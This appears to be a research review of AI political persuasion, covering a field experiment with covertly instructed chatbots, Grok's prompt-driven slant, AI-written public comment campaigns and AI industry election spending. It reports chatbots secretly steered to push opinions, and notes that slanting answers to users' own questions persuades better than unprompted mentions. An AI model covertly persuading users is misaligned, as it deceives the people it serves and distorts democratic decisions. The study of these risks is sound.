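A single overt conversation had about ten times the effect of eight weeks of covert persuasion. The one-point change in support is too small to distinguish from zero. The shift of 0.034 SD is barely statistically significant, with a margin of error from zero to 0.069, and even the top of that range is only a fifth of the overt effect. The models were persuasive enough in a test before the launch, when one overt conversation about UBI moved people by 0.56 SD with DeepSeek and 0.82 SD with Claude.

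### Why rarity isn't the whole explanation

The chatbot had few chances to persuade users. It raised UBI in only about 3.4% of the stealth group's conversations, and after five weeks just a third of the group had seen it mentioned. The researchers then added an economics story to the service's daily news digest and put suggested economic topics on the home page for all three groups. These changes raised exposure to 60% by the end. The researchers calculated that reaching 60% at the earlier pace would have taken another 11 weeks.

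To estimate the effect on people who actually encountered the argument, the researchers divided the average effect by the increase in exposure. The 60% figure isn't the right divisor, because it counts every mention of UBI, including those in which the chatbot failed to argue its assigned side. Among people who completed the final survey, the secret instruction raised the share who met the intended argument by 51 percentage points:

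0.034 ÷ 0.51 ≈ 0.07 SD

This assumes that the instruction could change opinions only through those conversations, which seems reasonable.

If the argument's rarity were the only problem, people who met it would have moved by 0.36 SD, as far as those in the overt conversation. Since 51% of the stealth group met it, the group's average would have been about 0.18 SD (0.51 × 0.36), five times what the researchers found. Rarity therefore halves the effect, and the further fivefold drop has another cause.

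Persuasion probably weakens partly because the remarks are brief. Sentences that mentioned UBI totaled a median of 54 words per stealth conversation, compared with 212 in the overt one. In the overt conversation, the AI also kept to the subject and answered the user's objections, while its stealth remarks appeared in the middle of conversations about something else.

Persuasion probably also weakens because its effect fades over time. The researchers measured the overt effect straight after the conversation, but a participant might have read the stealth argument weeks before the final survey. Among people who had a conversation suited to the topic within a day of that survey, the estimated effect on those exposed was 0.14 SD, about two-fifths of the overt effect. Within a week, the estimate was 0.09 SD. The comparison is only suggestive, because participants' own behaviour put them in these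 groups, but it is consistent with a small effect that soon fades.

The results show no sign that repetition compensated for this. Weekly surveys found no build-up in persuasion over the eight weeks. The third of participants whose earlier conversations offered the most openings for the argument encountered it 1.87 times on average, compared with 0.78 times for the bottom third, but were no more persuaded. This comparison is a weak test, because even if persuasion had risen in proportion to the number of conversations, the two groups would have differed by only about 0.03 SD, well within the margin of error.

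The models also had more difficulty arguing against UBI than for it. Participants encountered UBI more often when their chatbot favoured it, and the chatbot tended to make its case directly. Chatbots that were supposed to oppose UBI often acknowledged its benefits first. The stealth effect was 0.057 SD on people who had opposed UBI and 0.022 SD on those who had supported it. The overt conversation moved supporters more than opponents, so the smaller stealth effect on supporters can't be due to their being harder to persuade.

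### What a less cautious owner could do

A company could go further than the researchers did by writing a more aggressive instruction or training its model to persuade, but Velez and colleagues argue that users would notice. Even with the restrained instruction, the stealth group was 0.11 SD less willing than the control group to recommend the service or keep using it, and rated it as slightly more biased. But they sent about as many messages as everyone else and trusted the service as much. Participants were paid to stay, so the experiment can't show whether real customers would leave.

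The researchers conclude that a company would have to persuade openly to have a meaningful effect, and that open persuasion would be easier to regulate and more likely to anger customers. An earlier test on the same service suggests that covert persuasion may also work. During the four weeks of ordinary use, the researchers paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot. For a random half, they secretly instructed it to argue that social media benefits mental health, and for the rest it had to give a balanced account. The one-sided version moved opinions by 0.17 SD. The effect fell to 0.10 SD after three weeks and was too small to detect after nine.

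Velez and colleagues treat this as close to overt persuasion because participants had been told what to discuss. But the chatbot concealed its purpose, and the effect was five times that of the UBI instruction. An owner who wanted to stay hidden would therefore do better to slant the answers to users' own questions than to raise a subject unprompted. This result is less certain than the main one because the researchers hadn't preregistered the analysis.

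Some aspects of the main experiment exaggerate what stealth persuasion could do. Participants had a financial reason to talk to the chatbot often, the added features steered them towards economics, and opinions on a more partisan issue would probably be harder to shift. Other subjects also come up less often than everyday money and work topics, which appeared in 4.5% of conversations. Immigration appeared in 0.3% and abortion in 0.04%. A bill on AI safety testing would be obscure, like UBI, but it has less to do with household budgets.

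Participants also knew they were in a study and might encounter persuasive information, which probably made them warier. Orchinik and Rand (2026) found in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* that a short warning before a conversation offers some protection. But this wariness is unlikely to explain a tenfold gap, because everyone in the field experiment had agreed to the same terms, including the people who moved 0.36 SD.

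Fewer than one in a thousand invited voters took part, and those who did were more Democratic and more politically engaged than other voters in their states. The researchers cancelled a planned follow-up when they saw how small the stealth effect was, so how long it lasts is unknown.

### Long relationships with a chatbot

The concern in early essays on AI persuasion was that people would trust AI companions like a friend or partner. An assistant that has helped someone for years might have more influence than one they have used for only four weeks.

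In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) had 2,028 UK adults talk to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers adjusted the model's internal activity to make some versions warm and eager for a relationship and others cold and formal. People felt sadder about parting from the warm versions, by 6 points on a 100-point scale, and relied on them slightly more, which included acting on their advice. They also found the warm versions more engaging, but the difference fell from 11 points in the first session to 4 in the twentieth.

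The topic of conversation affected reliance more than the chatbot's warmth did. People who discussed emotional and personal matters scored 8.6 points higher on reliance than people who discussed UK policy debates, and the gap widened over the month. If attachment does give a chatbot political influence, that influence may come from conversations that aren't about politics. These results concern attachment, though, and people can be fond of a chatbot without adopting the political views it expresses.

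Memory and personal data seem to add little to a chatbot's persuasiveness. In *Tailored to you*, a five-day trial at Google DeepMind, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) gave 992 people relationship advice from a chatbot that remembered earlier conversations, one that had a profile of the user, or one that had neither. In all three groups, people felt closer to the chatbot each day and became more willing to take its advice. After the first session, people with a personalised version were less willing to take advice than those without one, perhaps because a chatbot that seemed to know them too soon felt intrusive.

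People may trust AI so much from the start that a long relationship can add little. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants answered reasoning questions and then discussed five of them with an adviser. Their reliance on AI started high and fell only when they saw evidence of mistakes. When they learned the correct answer after each conversation, they followed an always-right AI adviser 67% of the time and an always-wrong one 21% of the time. Without that feedback, the always-wrong adviser persuaded them 48% of the time and the always-right one 38%.

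Voters seldom get such feedback on political questions. Nobody gives them the correct answer on whether an AI law would harm innovation, for example, so a biased chatbot could keep its users' trust for a long time. The questions in these experiments were mostly puzzles in physics, probability and logic, and people have less reason to defend an opinion on those than on politics.

The field experiment offers only weak evidence on whether trust increases persuasion. Trust in the service rose from 3.27 to 3.42 out of 5 before the secret instruction began. The instruction's effect was 0.060 SD among people who trusted the service and 0.021 SD among those who didn't, a difference that could easily be chance. An experiment lasting a year or more, with a chatbot people already use, would be far more informative.

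### How Grok's steering came to light

Grok is the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X. On 14 May 2025 it began replying to unrelated questions with comments about "white genocide" in South Africa, an allegation that the South African government strongly denies. Musk had often made similar claims. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* describes a user who asked about a baseball player's salary and received an explanation of the supposed genocide.

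Jen Golbeck, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, got much the same reply when she posted a photograph from a dog show. Because the answers were nearly identical, she concluded that someone had written the response into the system and that a mistake was making it appear too often (Newsday, 2025). The replies stopped within hours. Almost two days after the change, xAI blamed an employee for an "unauthorized modification" to the prompt. It promised to publish Grok's prompts and to stop staff changing them without review.

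Whatever the employee's motive, a single edit changed what Grok told people across the network. Users caught it quickly because the answers were absurdly off topic and Grok posted them in public, where people could compare them. In private conversations, each user would have seen one odd reply and might have dismissed it as a glitch.

Changes to Grok's answers on political questions were harder to spot. The New York Times asked Grok 41 political questions under the successive prompts xAI had used, according to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers*. By 11 July 2025, the updates had moved more than half the answers to the right, particularly on government and the economy. Grok still leaned left on social issues such as abortion, so prompts gave the company only partial control. A version sold to businesses without these instructions gave much more neutral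 answers.

Such a slant doesn't need an awkward change of subject, because users have already asked the question. Finding it took a systematic comparison of answers, the basic method of an audit. Reporters could recreate the older behaviour because they had the old prompts. If a company trained the same slant into a model, there would be no prompt to compare, but outsiders could still test the answers. The Times measured what Grok wrote, but not whether it changed users' opinions.

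### How often people ask about politics

If slanted answers are the more promising route to persuasion, their reach depends on how often people ask about politics. Free Systems' *Mapping America's Political Conversations with Claude* analysed data that Anthropic released on conversations in April and May 2026. Politics made up about half a percent of American conversations with Claude, about the same as home furnishing, and ranked 66th out of 189 topics. Most of the political conversations produced an explanation or an analysis, and only 3% ended in advice or a recommendation.

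Elections increase this interest. In states that held primaries in May, the political share rose by about 20% relative to states that voted later. Even so, elections and voting made up only 0.51% of American conversations in the last week of September, and requests for a voting recommendation about 0.01%, according to Anthropic figures cited by Velez and colleagues. A broader category of politics, public policy and social issues made up 5.75%. Questions about an AI bill would mostly fall into that broader category, so a company interested in legislation would have more opportunities to persuade users than the 0.51% figure suggests.

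A small share of conversations can still involve many people. On the field experiment's platform, 1,501 conversations during the eight weeks, or 0.74%, concerned the midterm elections. That is about one for every two participants, though some people probably had several and most had none. Claude's users rely on it heavily for work and study, so they may also differ from other chatbots' users.

These conversations could matter even if there are few of them. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes a liberal Democrat in Los Angeles who asked Claude how to vote strategically in the mayoral primary to stop a Republican candidate. Claude advised voting for the incumbent, Karen Bass, over another Democrat, Nithya Raman. Velez and colleagues expect people who discuss politics with chatbots to be unusually engaged and therefore hard to persuade. This voter was engaged but undecided, and asked for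 advice when it could still affect their vote.

### From one conversation to an electorate

A simple formula combines these findings:

effect on the electorate = share of voters reached × average effect on those reached × share of the effect that persists until the vote

The numbers in the table are illustrations, not forecasts.

| Invented case | Share reached | Effect on those reached (points) | Share that persists | Effect on the electorate (points) |
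| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A campaign advertises an openly persuasive chatbot | 1% | 20 | 40% | 0.08 |
| A popular assistant slips in brief arguments | 20% | 2 | 50% | 0.2 |
| The assistant slants its answers when users ask about the issue | 10% | 10 | 40% | 0.4 |
| It does the same in the last days before a vote, when more people ask | 30% | 10 | 90% | 2.7 |

The 20-point effect is close to the field experiment's result for an overt conversation, and the 2-point effect is close to its result for people who encountered the stealth argument. The 10 points for slanted answers is a guess based on the social media test, which had about half the effect of the overt conversation. The 40% persistence is about what Hackenburg and colleagues measured after a month in the UK. The reach figures don't come from any experiment, yet they are the largest source of the difference between the last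 case and the others.

In an electorate of 100 million, 0.2 percentage points is 200,000 people, enough to decide a very close contest. The formula leaves out rival persuaders, who would cancel part of the effect. It also assumes that the people reached are typical voters, so the true figure would be lower if most of them had already made up their minds.

Fading matters less in an election or a referendum, because the effect of persuasion has to last only until polling day. But a legislature may take months over a bill, so a company that wanted to keep the public opposed to the bill would have to repeat its argument as the effect faded. Each repetition would give users and journalists another chance to notice what the company was doing.

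## How AI can be used to block a regulation

A company that wants to stop a rule may not have to keep public opinion against it for months, which is hard. The few people who make the decision learn about public opinion partly from the messages they receive. If those messages convince them that voters are angry, the rule can fail even though no voter has changed their mind. The main ways to reach these decision-makers are public consultations, letters to legislators and lobbying.

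In a public consultation, a regulator publishes a draft rule and invites comments before deciding. US federal agencies have to consider the comments and answer the significant points, but they don't have to follow the majority. One comment that exposes an error in the cost estimates can matter more than ten thousand that merely object. An analysis in the Yale Journal on Regulation, cited in *Who Gets Heeded?* (2026), found that only a third of proposed obligations survive into the final rule, though comments may not be the reason. Local boards differ from federal agencies because many of their members are elected politicians, who may also treat the number of comments as a sign of how many voters care.

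Legislators draw a similar inference from letters. People who write aren't typical voters, but writing takes effort, so a letter indicates strong feeling. Christopher Cabaldon, a California state senator, makes this point in Planning Magazine's *Your Online Public Engagement is Under Attack from AI*. Expressing an opinion to the government has always taken "some friction, some effort", and AI can reduce that effort to zero.

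Officials can recognise form letters by their identical wording and count them as a single campaign. A language model can give every letter its own tone, length and family story, so that one campaign looks like thousands of people writing independently.

AI-written letters can make a flood of mail weaker evidence of broad opposition to a rule, as an invented example shows. An official thinks broad and thin opposition are equally likely. Broad opposition would produce a flood of varied letters 80% of the time, and thin opposition only 5% of the time. When the flood comes, the official should be 94% sure that opposition is broad (0.80 ÷ 0.85). If AI raises the 5% to 60%, the same flood justifies only 57% confidence (0.80 ÷ 1.40). A campaign can exploit officials who haven't noticed the change, because they will still be 94% sure. Once officials do notice, they learn little from any letter,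 including the honest ones.

Using AI to write 20,000 letters of 200 words each would cost a little over $50, at an illustrative price of $10 per million tokens (word fragments, about four for every three words). Reviewing them would take one person nearly ten months of full-time work, based on the estimate of about five minutes per comment in PNNL's *CommentNEPA* (2025), a presentation by a US national laboratory.

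*AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* (Lee, 2026) reports that the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention now uses AI to judge whether each commenter supports or opposes a rule, and that the Department of Transportation uses it to detect sentiment. This saves time, but mass-produced comments distort a tally of supporters and opponents.

Lobbyists give officials technical knowledge, draft wording and warnings about who will object. Officials know who the lobbyist is, and a lobbyist who misleads them risks losing access. AI-generated text therefore does less damage to lobbying than to channels where officials can't tell who is writing. However, a thorough briefing no longer suggests that somebody cared enough to pay for weeks of research, because AI can produce one quickly.

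### The South Coast air quality vote

The most frequently cited case comes from the South Coast Air Quality Management District, which regulates air pollution for more than 17 million people in and around Los Angeles. Its staff spent nearly two years on two rules meant to move households from gas furnaces and water heaters to electric heat pumps. The rules set sales targets for heat pumps, rising from 30% of heater sales in 2027 to 90% in 2036, and fees of $50 to $500 on gas appliances. The district estimated that the rules would have saved about 2,500 lives (Takemura, *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?*). On 6 June 2025, the board voted 7 to 5 to reject them, against its staff's recommendation.

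Before the vote, the district received more than 20,000 emails opposing the rules. It normally gets fewer than ten comments on an agenda item. The emails came through CiviClick, a Washington company that called itself "the first and best AI-powered grassroots advocacy platform". GovTech's *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*, which reprints a Los Angeles Times investigation from February 2026, names Matt Klink as the consultant behind the campaign. He is a partner at California Strategies, a lobbying firm whose clients include Sempra, the parent company of the Southern California Gas Company (SoCalGas). Klink did not answer the newspaper's questions about who paid for the campaign.

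Klink had already taken credit in public. He called CiviClick's work "the ultimate difference" in a sponsored interview, Campaigns and Elections' *How a David vs. Goliath Policy Fight in California*, and said the goal had been "real emails from real voters". Chazz Clevinger, CiviClick's chief executive, said the firm had approached more than half a million people. The district amended the rules halfway through, and its staff pointed out that people were commenting on the old version. Klink then ran the campaign again and got three times as many emails. With a total of about 20,000, that would mean roughly 5,000 in the first round and 15,000 in the second. Both men were advertising their services, so they had a reason to exaggerate their influence.

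The emails made the district's staff suspicious. One thanked Wayne Nastri, the district's executive officer, for opposing a rule that his own agency had written. Several messages under different names came from the same CiviClick address, although this could happen innocently if a platform forwards mail for its users. The staff then asked 172 of the named senders whether they had sent the emails. Of the five who replied, two confirmed that they had, and three said they knew nothing about them.

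Five replies are too few to show how many of the 20,000 emails were unauthorised. Even if the five were a random sample, the true share could be anywhere from about 15% to 95%. They probably weren't random, since people had more reason to reply if they hadn't written the email sent in their name. The district said it couldn't draw a definitive conclusion about the whole batch.

Nobody has publicly shown that AI wrote any of the emails. Clevinger told the Los Angeles Times and Canary Media, where Takemura's article appeared, that this campaign did not use AI, but confirmed that the company sells AI tools for personalising messages. In the sponsored interview, Clevinger had boasted of "personalized 1-to-1 messages" in place of standard form letters. AI tools can produce such messages, but so can templates. The district examined the emails' language patterns and metadata and found them suspect,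 according to Planning Magazine, but did not establish that AI wrote them. Carnegie Endowment (2026) nevertheless presents "at least 20,000 AI-generated public comments" as fact.

Whether a resident approved a letter sent in their name matters more than whether AI wrote it. A letter that AI drafted can still express the views of a resident who read and approved it, but a letter forged in a resident's name misrepresents their views even if a person typed it by hand.

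The evidence that the emails decided the vote is also thin. People inside the agency told the Los Angeles Times that the emails almost certainly influenced the board, but the article names no member whose vote they changed. One switch from no to yes would have produced a 6–6 tie and two would have passed the rules, although Clevinger said the campaign "won by one vote". It is quite plausible that an unprecedented number of emails swayed one or two politicians, but nobody can check this without knowing how they would have voted otherwise.

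The board was also under other pressure. SoCalGas and its allies urged mayors and other officials to speak against the rules. The company called its outreach a regular part of rule-making, according to Floodlight's *The gas lobby is weakening Southern California’s boldest clean-air plan in decades*. Klink counted almost 40 local governments and nearly 100 business and community groups opposed to the rules. In the weeks before the vote, a federal prosecutor warned the board that any ban or penalty on gas appliances would end in court. Two years earlier, an appeals court had struck down Berkeley's ban on gas in new buildings.

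About 250 people also joined the meeting, and many objected to the cost. They all seemed to be real people, according to Legal Planet's *A.I. Pollution in the Air — and the Public Comments* (2026). CiviClick may not have been the only bulk sender. Supporters of the rules built a searchable database of the comments, *Was an AI-generated public comment filed in your name?*, and attribute many of them to a second firm, Swing Strategies. Supporters had also sent the board thousands of comments of their own, according to the Sierra Club, an environmental group that backed the rules, in CleanTechnica's *Advocates Call on California Attorney General, LA District Attorney to Investigate*.

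CleanTechnica's *California Lawmakers Urge Attorney General to Investigate AI Astroturf Campaign* (2026) reports that 22 state and local officials asked California's attorney general and four district attorneys in March 2026 to investigate the campaign. Takemura found that no formal investigation had begun by mid-March, and in June Planning Magazine still mentioned only calls for one. An investigator with the power to demand CiviClick's records could find out who agreed to send which messages, which would settle far more than further analysis of their wording. The board has sent the rules back to a committee without setting a date to reconsider them.

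### Similar campaigns elsewhere

Officials in at least three other places have received messages from people who denied sending them or who may not exist.

| Place | Messages | Signs of false identity | Sign of AI writing | Decision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| San Francisco Bay Area | At least 85 emails against limits on gas water heaters | At least 10 people had not consented | The platform, Speak4, advertises AI features | Staff recommended a one-year delay |
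| Forsyth County, North Carolina | 1,000 to 1,500 emails for a gas pipeline, sent through CiviClick | People denied writing when commissioners replied to them | None; the emails were nearly identical | Commissioners voted unanimously to raise objections to the pipeline |
| Morrow County, Ohio | Comments against a solar farm | At least 34 apparently false names or addresses | None reported | Regulators blocked the solar farm |

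According to Sierra Club (2026), an industry association called the Common Sense Coalition ran the campaign behind the Bay Area emails, with support from a business group, the Bay Area Council. *Chevron Gave $150K to Bay Area Group Accused of Using AI* (Green, 2026) reports that the oil company Chevron gave the council about $150,000 in the second quarter of 2026. The San Francisco Chronicle had exposed the emails in March, before that quarter began, so the donation is weak evidence that Chevron paid for them. But it shows that a company regulated by the air district was funding the council while the council campaigned against the rule.

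In North Carolina the campaign backfired. *How mass emails eroded support for a North Carolina pipeline* (Soraghan, 2025) reports that Dan Besse, a county commissioner, knew something strange was going on before he opened a message of support from "sexdemon@mocospace.com". Besse asked what such sloppy advocacy implied about how the company maintains its pipes. The commissioners had other concerns about safety and the environment, so the emails weren't the main reason for their vote, but the company lost some trust because of them.

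The same episode suggests how both sides can believe they are telling the truth about whether residents consented. Williams, the pipeline company, insisted that residents had chosen to take part. Its representative then told the commissioners that people had opted in on a "holistic basis of energy infrastructure". On this view, someone who once ticked a box in favour of reliable energy might have agreed to a letter about a pipeline they had never heard of. Clevinger told Soraghan that CiviClick "does not run campaigns for anyone", which is hard to reconcile with the outreach the company claimed to have done in California.

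The Ohio comments may have made no difference. Kowalski, another Canary Media reporter, found that the state's regulators acknowledged the suspicious comments but based their decision on opposition from local governments. Those governments may have heard from genuine opponents, or the comments may have influenced them. Solar Builder's *Did fake public comments cancel a 94 MW Ohio solar project?* reports that journalists looked up 34 commenters in voter and telephone records and could match only one to the stated town. Any small agency could make the same check in a day or two, but SEJ's *Ohio Grapples With Fake Comments On Clean Energy* reports that Ohio's regulators have done little about the problem.

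These cases are probably not a representative sample. Environmental groups and reporters who cover clean energy uncovered most of them, so campaigns on other subjects, or by environmental advocates, would be less likely to come to light. Clumsy campaigns are also easier to catch. Well-made AI letters, sent with the signers' consent, might already have swayed a board without being reported.

### The net neutrality comments of 2017

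Mass forgery of public comments predates chatbots. In 2017, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US telecoms regulator, proposed repealing its net neutrality rules, which stopped internet providers from blocking or slowing particular websites. The FCC received more than 22 million comments, and the New York attorney general concluded in a 2021 report that nearly 18 million of them were fake.

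A group funded by large broadband companies spent $4.2 million to produce more than 8.5 million fake comments against net neutrality, or about 50 cents each. The marketing firms it hired were supposed to recruit real supporters with offers such as prizes and gift cards, but several of them fabricated consent and used names they already had. A 19-year-old student used simple software to submit 7.7 million comments supporting net neutrality under invented names.

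Campaigns could vary the wording of comments even without AI. Jeff Kao, a data scientist, found in 2017 that at least 1.3 million comments in favour of repeal came from one template in which software had swapped phrases for synonyms. Kao could detect them because the interchangeable phrases always came in the same order. Text from a language model has no such fixed order, so AI would have made the comments much harder to detect. It would hardly have lowered the price, because the 50 cents went on names and addresses rather than on writing.

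The FCC repealed the rules that December in a 3–2 party-line vote. Its chairman had proposed the repeal before the fake comments arrived, so the comments probably didn't cause it, though they may have given it political cover. A local board is more exposed to such a campaign. The South Coast district received about a thousandth as many comments as the FCC, but its members were used to getting almost none.

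The comparison also suggests that an investigation with access to company records could answer the South Coast questions. The South Coast staff had only the emails and five replies. The attorney general's investigators had the marketing firms' internal records and still needed more than three years to work out which comments were fake. Three of the firms then paid over $4.4 million in penalties.

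### Letters that legislators answered

In 2019 Max Weiss, a Harvard student, tested whether officials could recognise AI text. He used GPT-2, a forerunner of ChatGPT, to write 1,001 comments on a proposal to change Idaho's health programme for people on low incomes. They made up more than half of the comments the federal government received on the proposal. Weiss then told the officials and withdrew the comments. When he showed a sample to survey participants, they did no better than chance at telling the AI comments from human ones.

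Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner, political scientists at Cornell University, ran a larger test on legislators in 2020. Students wrote left-wing and right-wing letters on six issues, including guns, taxes and policing. The researchers gave these to GPT-3 as examples, and it generated hundreds more. They then sent about 35,000 emails, some written by students and some by GPT-3, to roughly 7,200 state legislators. They counted the replies, reasoning that an office wouldn't answer a letter it recognised as machine-made.

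On three of the issues, there was no clear difference in the response rate. On the other three, legislators answered the AI's letters less often, but only by about two percentage points. Because the letters were randomly assigned, this is solid evidence about whether such letters could pass as a constituent's. It is weaker evidence about influence, since staff may answer letters out of routine and the experiment didn't measure votes.

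Current models write far better than GPT-3, so the small gap has probably closed. But few legislators had heard of language models in 2020, and now many use them. *Detecting undisclosed LLM-generated content in parliamentary texts* (Suvanto, McGlinchey and colleagues, 2026) found a steady rise in undisclosed AI writing in British and Swedish parliamentary texts from 2022 onwards, using a classifier trained on parliamentary documents from before language models and AI-written versions of them. Staff who draft with AI every day may be better at spotting it, or may stop finding it suspicious.

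Agencies are growing suspicious, and some are considering systems to screen out comments that may come from AI, according to a Bloomberg report quoted in Political Wire's *AI-Powered Emails Invade Public Comments Process* (2026). Such a filter would also block real residents who used a chatbot to help them write, and it would miss forged comments written without AI.

A campaign may not need to forge letters. In the petition experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, chatbots got many more real people to sign, mostly people who already agreed. A company could use the same approach to collect thousands of genuine letters from willing residents. An official who checked the names would find nothing wrong, but the letters would still overstate how many people cared enough to write unprompted.

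### Lobbying at the pressure points

Nathan Sanders, a data scientist, and Bruce Schneier, a security researcher, argued in *How ChatGPT Hijacks Democracy* (2023) that AI-targeted lobbying would be a more sophisticated danger than mass comments. A capable system would first analyse a legislature as a network to find who has the most leverage over a policy. It would concentrate on undecided members of the committee that controls the bill, then turn to the majority party as a floor vote approached. A language model would write messages to suit each target. Knowing whom to press is of little use without a good message, and vice versa.

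Another of their essays from that year, *How AI Could Write Our Laws*, is about tiny amendments that benefit a narrow interest and that hardly anyone notices. AI might search for such changes, predict their effects and find the legislators most likely to propose them. For a company facing regulation, this could be more useful than 20,000 emails, because changing a single definition can exempt its product without the public hearing about it.

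AI can already do some of the work of blocking a regulation. In 2023, John Nay, a researcher at Stanford, tested whether a model from the GPT-3.5 family could tell if a bill in Congress mattered to a given company and then draft a letter to the bill's sponsor. It judged relevance correctly 75% of the time, compared with 71% for always answering "irrelevant". Today's models would presumably do much better. Later in 2023, the city council of Porto Alegre, Brazil, unanimously passed an ordinance about stolen water meters that ChatGPT had written. The other councillors learned this only afterwards, because the one who proposed it had not told them. The ordinance was harmless, but the case shows that legislators can pass AI-written text without knowing its source.

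AI did not choose which politicians to press in any of these cases. The South Coast campaign looks a lot like the strategy Sanders and Schneier described, with a small board, a close vote and messages adapted to local voters, but the people who ran it say they did the targeting themselves. Klink concentrated on Riverside and San Bernardino counties because developers were building new homes there, and CiviClick worked out that most board members were also county supervisors or city politicians, who answered to voters in those roles.

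The lack of a known case is only weak evidence that AI isn't being used this way. American lobbyists have to report their clients and spending, but not the software they use, and the text of an amendment doesn't show whether AI helped someone think of it. Still, AI may help least with the hardest part of lobbying. Voting records and donations are public, but whether a committee chair is tired of a certain donor or owes a colleague a favour usually isn't. Large companies already pay people who know such things.

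AI would make more difference to organisations that can't afford a lobbyist, and to decisions too small to justify hiring one. Researching each member of a county board used to cost more than most county decisions were worth to anyone. An AI system could research the members of hundreds of boards at once. Many of these boards rarely get enough mail to judge whether a week's mail is unusual.

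## Whether persuasion has stopped rules on AI so far

A large volume of mail may have helped sway a small air-quality board in Los Angeles. The campaign over rules on AI has been far larger and more open. People who own, run or invest in AI companies have spent tens of millions of dollars on American elections, mostly through ordinary political advertising. The results are good evidence of what such spending can achieve, but only indirect evidence of whether a chatbot could turn the public against an AI law.

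The largest industry group is Leading the Future, a network of super PACs, which are committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums on an election as long as they don't coordinate with a candidate. Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, reports that the group launched in August 2025 with about $100 million and wants light regulation and one national rulebook that overrides state laws. The venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife gave another $25 million.

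A rival network, Public First, wants stronger safeguards. *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026), a guide to the groups involved, reports that Anthropic has given $40 million to Public First's nonprofit arm. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic barred the nonprofit from spending the company's money on elections, though Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, personally gave the network $1 million. Two newer groups, Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together, draw on AI workers, teachers' unions and Democratic donors. They want to make the industry's money a liability for politicians who take it.

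One condition for persuasion to defeat regulation is that the people who control the leading models agree on blocking rules. They don't agree, and some of them are paying to get rules passed.

### Reconciling the totals

Published spending figures for the 2026 midterms range from $72 million to $250 million, mainly because they count different things. The highest, from White's *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways* (2026), also includes cryptocurrency companies. White's later article, *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (2026), puts crypto's share at $170 million, which leaves about $80 million for AI. That is close to the $79 million across 68 seats in Congress that Stan takes from White's tracker.

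Gage's total of $72.3 million comes from a different tracker, which uses federal filings up to 6 November. On its figures, the groups that want stronger rules spent $44.4 million, over half as much again as the industry side's $27.9 million. The trackers' figures differ even for single races. For the Senate race in South Carolina, estimates of the industry's spending are $3.2 million, $4.1 million and $4.8 million.

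By April, Leading the Future and its affiliates said they had raised more than $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). The network ended the campaign with just over $20 million, so its spending on candidates for Congress explains only part of the difference. Some of the rest went to other contests, such as the race for governor of Florida, where the network funded a committee supporting Byron Donalds (WYSU, 2026). The network may also never have received some of the money. The Brockmans had promised $50 million, but Stan (2026), in *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation*, reports that Brockman told OpenAI's staff in the autumn that there were no plans to pay the second half.

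### How the candidates fared

The most expensive fight was the Democratic primary in New York's 12th District, where Alex Bores, a co-author of the state's AI safety law, was a candidate. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million opposing Bores, and Public First spent about $15 million in support. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety, so the industry network saw a prominent opponent defeated but didn't gain an ally. It is also unclear whether the advertising decided the result. In Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026), a critic of the network pointed out that it hadn't celebrated, and took this as a sign that it knew it wasn't responsible.

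The AI and crypto industries mostly lost in Illinois too, according to *AI and Crypto spent nearly $20 million to reshape Illinois’s Democratic primaries* (Brown, 2026).

| Group | Won | Lost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Leading the Future | Safe seats, plus Jared Moskowitz (Democrat, Florida) | Darline Graham (Republican, South Carolina), Aaron Flint (Republican, Montana), Laurie Buckhout (Republican, North Carolina) |
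| Public First | Democrats Manny Rutinel, Brian Poindexter, Bob Brooks and Scott Wiener; Republican Pete Ricketts | Republicans Carlos De La Cruz, Rhett Marques, Scott Singer and Alex Mealer |
| Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together | Every candidate they opposed lost | None |

Gage credits the last two groups with 11 wins out of 11. Those wins involve ten candidates, nine of them Republicans, because both groups opposed Jon Husted in Ohio. Democrats gained more than 40 House seats that year, and Gage warns that the effect of the money is hard to separate from the national swing to Democrats.

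The table suggests that the Democratic wave explains most of these results. Of the 13 candidates it names for the two big networks, all five Democrats won and seven of the eight Republicans lost, so a candidate's party would have predicted 12 of the 13 results. The funder's side in the AI debate would have been a much worse predictor, since Public First won five races and lost four. In Florida's 25th District, the two networks backed different candidates, and the industry's choice won. Rich donors with no particular interest in AI law also did badly. *This might just be the biggest defeat for big money in politics* (Gioino, 2026) lists the billionaires Vivek Ramaswamy and Rick Jackson, who both lost their own races.

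Leading the Future says it is committed for several elections and that "2028 will show who actually cares". Public First called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts", without mentioning how many of its own Republican candidates lost. OpenAI's Sam Altman had already said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

Groups like these can also quote high success rates, but White explains why those rates mean little. Fairshake, the crypto network that served as a model for Leading the Future, won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite and 10 of the 18 that were competitive. Backing safe winners doesn't change results, but it rewards friendly politicians and discourages others from voting against the group's interests. Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, most of it on safe seats. The safe-seat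 spending was aimed at legislators more than at voters. Election results can't show whether it worked, because they don't record when a politician drops a bill to avoid an $8 million attack.

At least one state legislator, Utah Republican Doug Fiefia, did not drop an AI transparency bill when the White House pressed him to. He campaigned against super PAC money and won election to the state senate, according to Axios.

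### The votes on data centres

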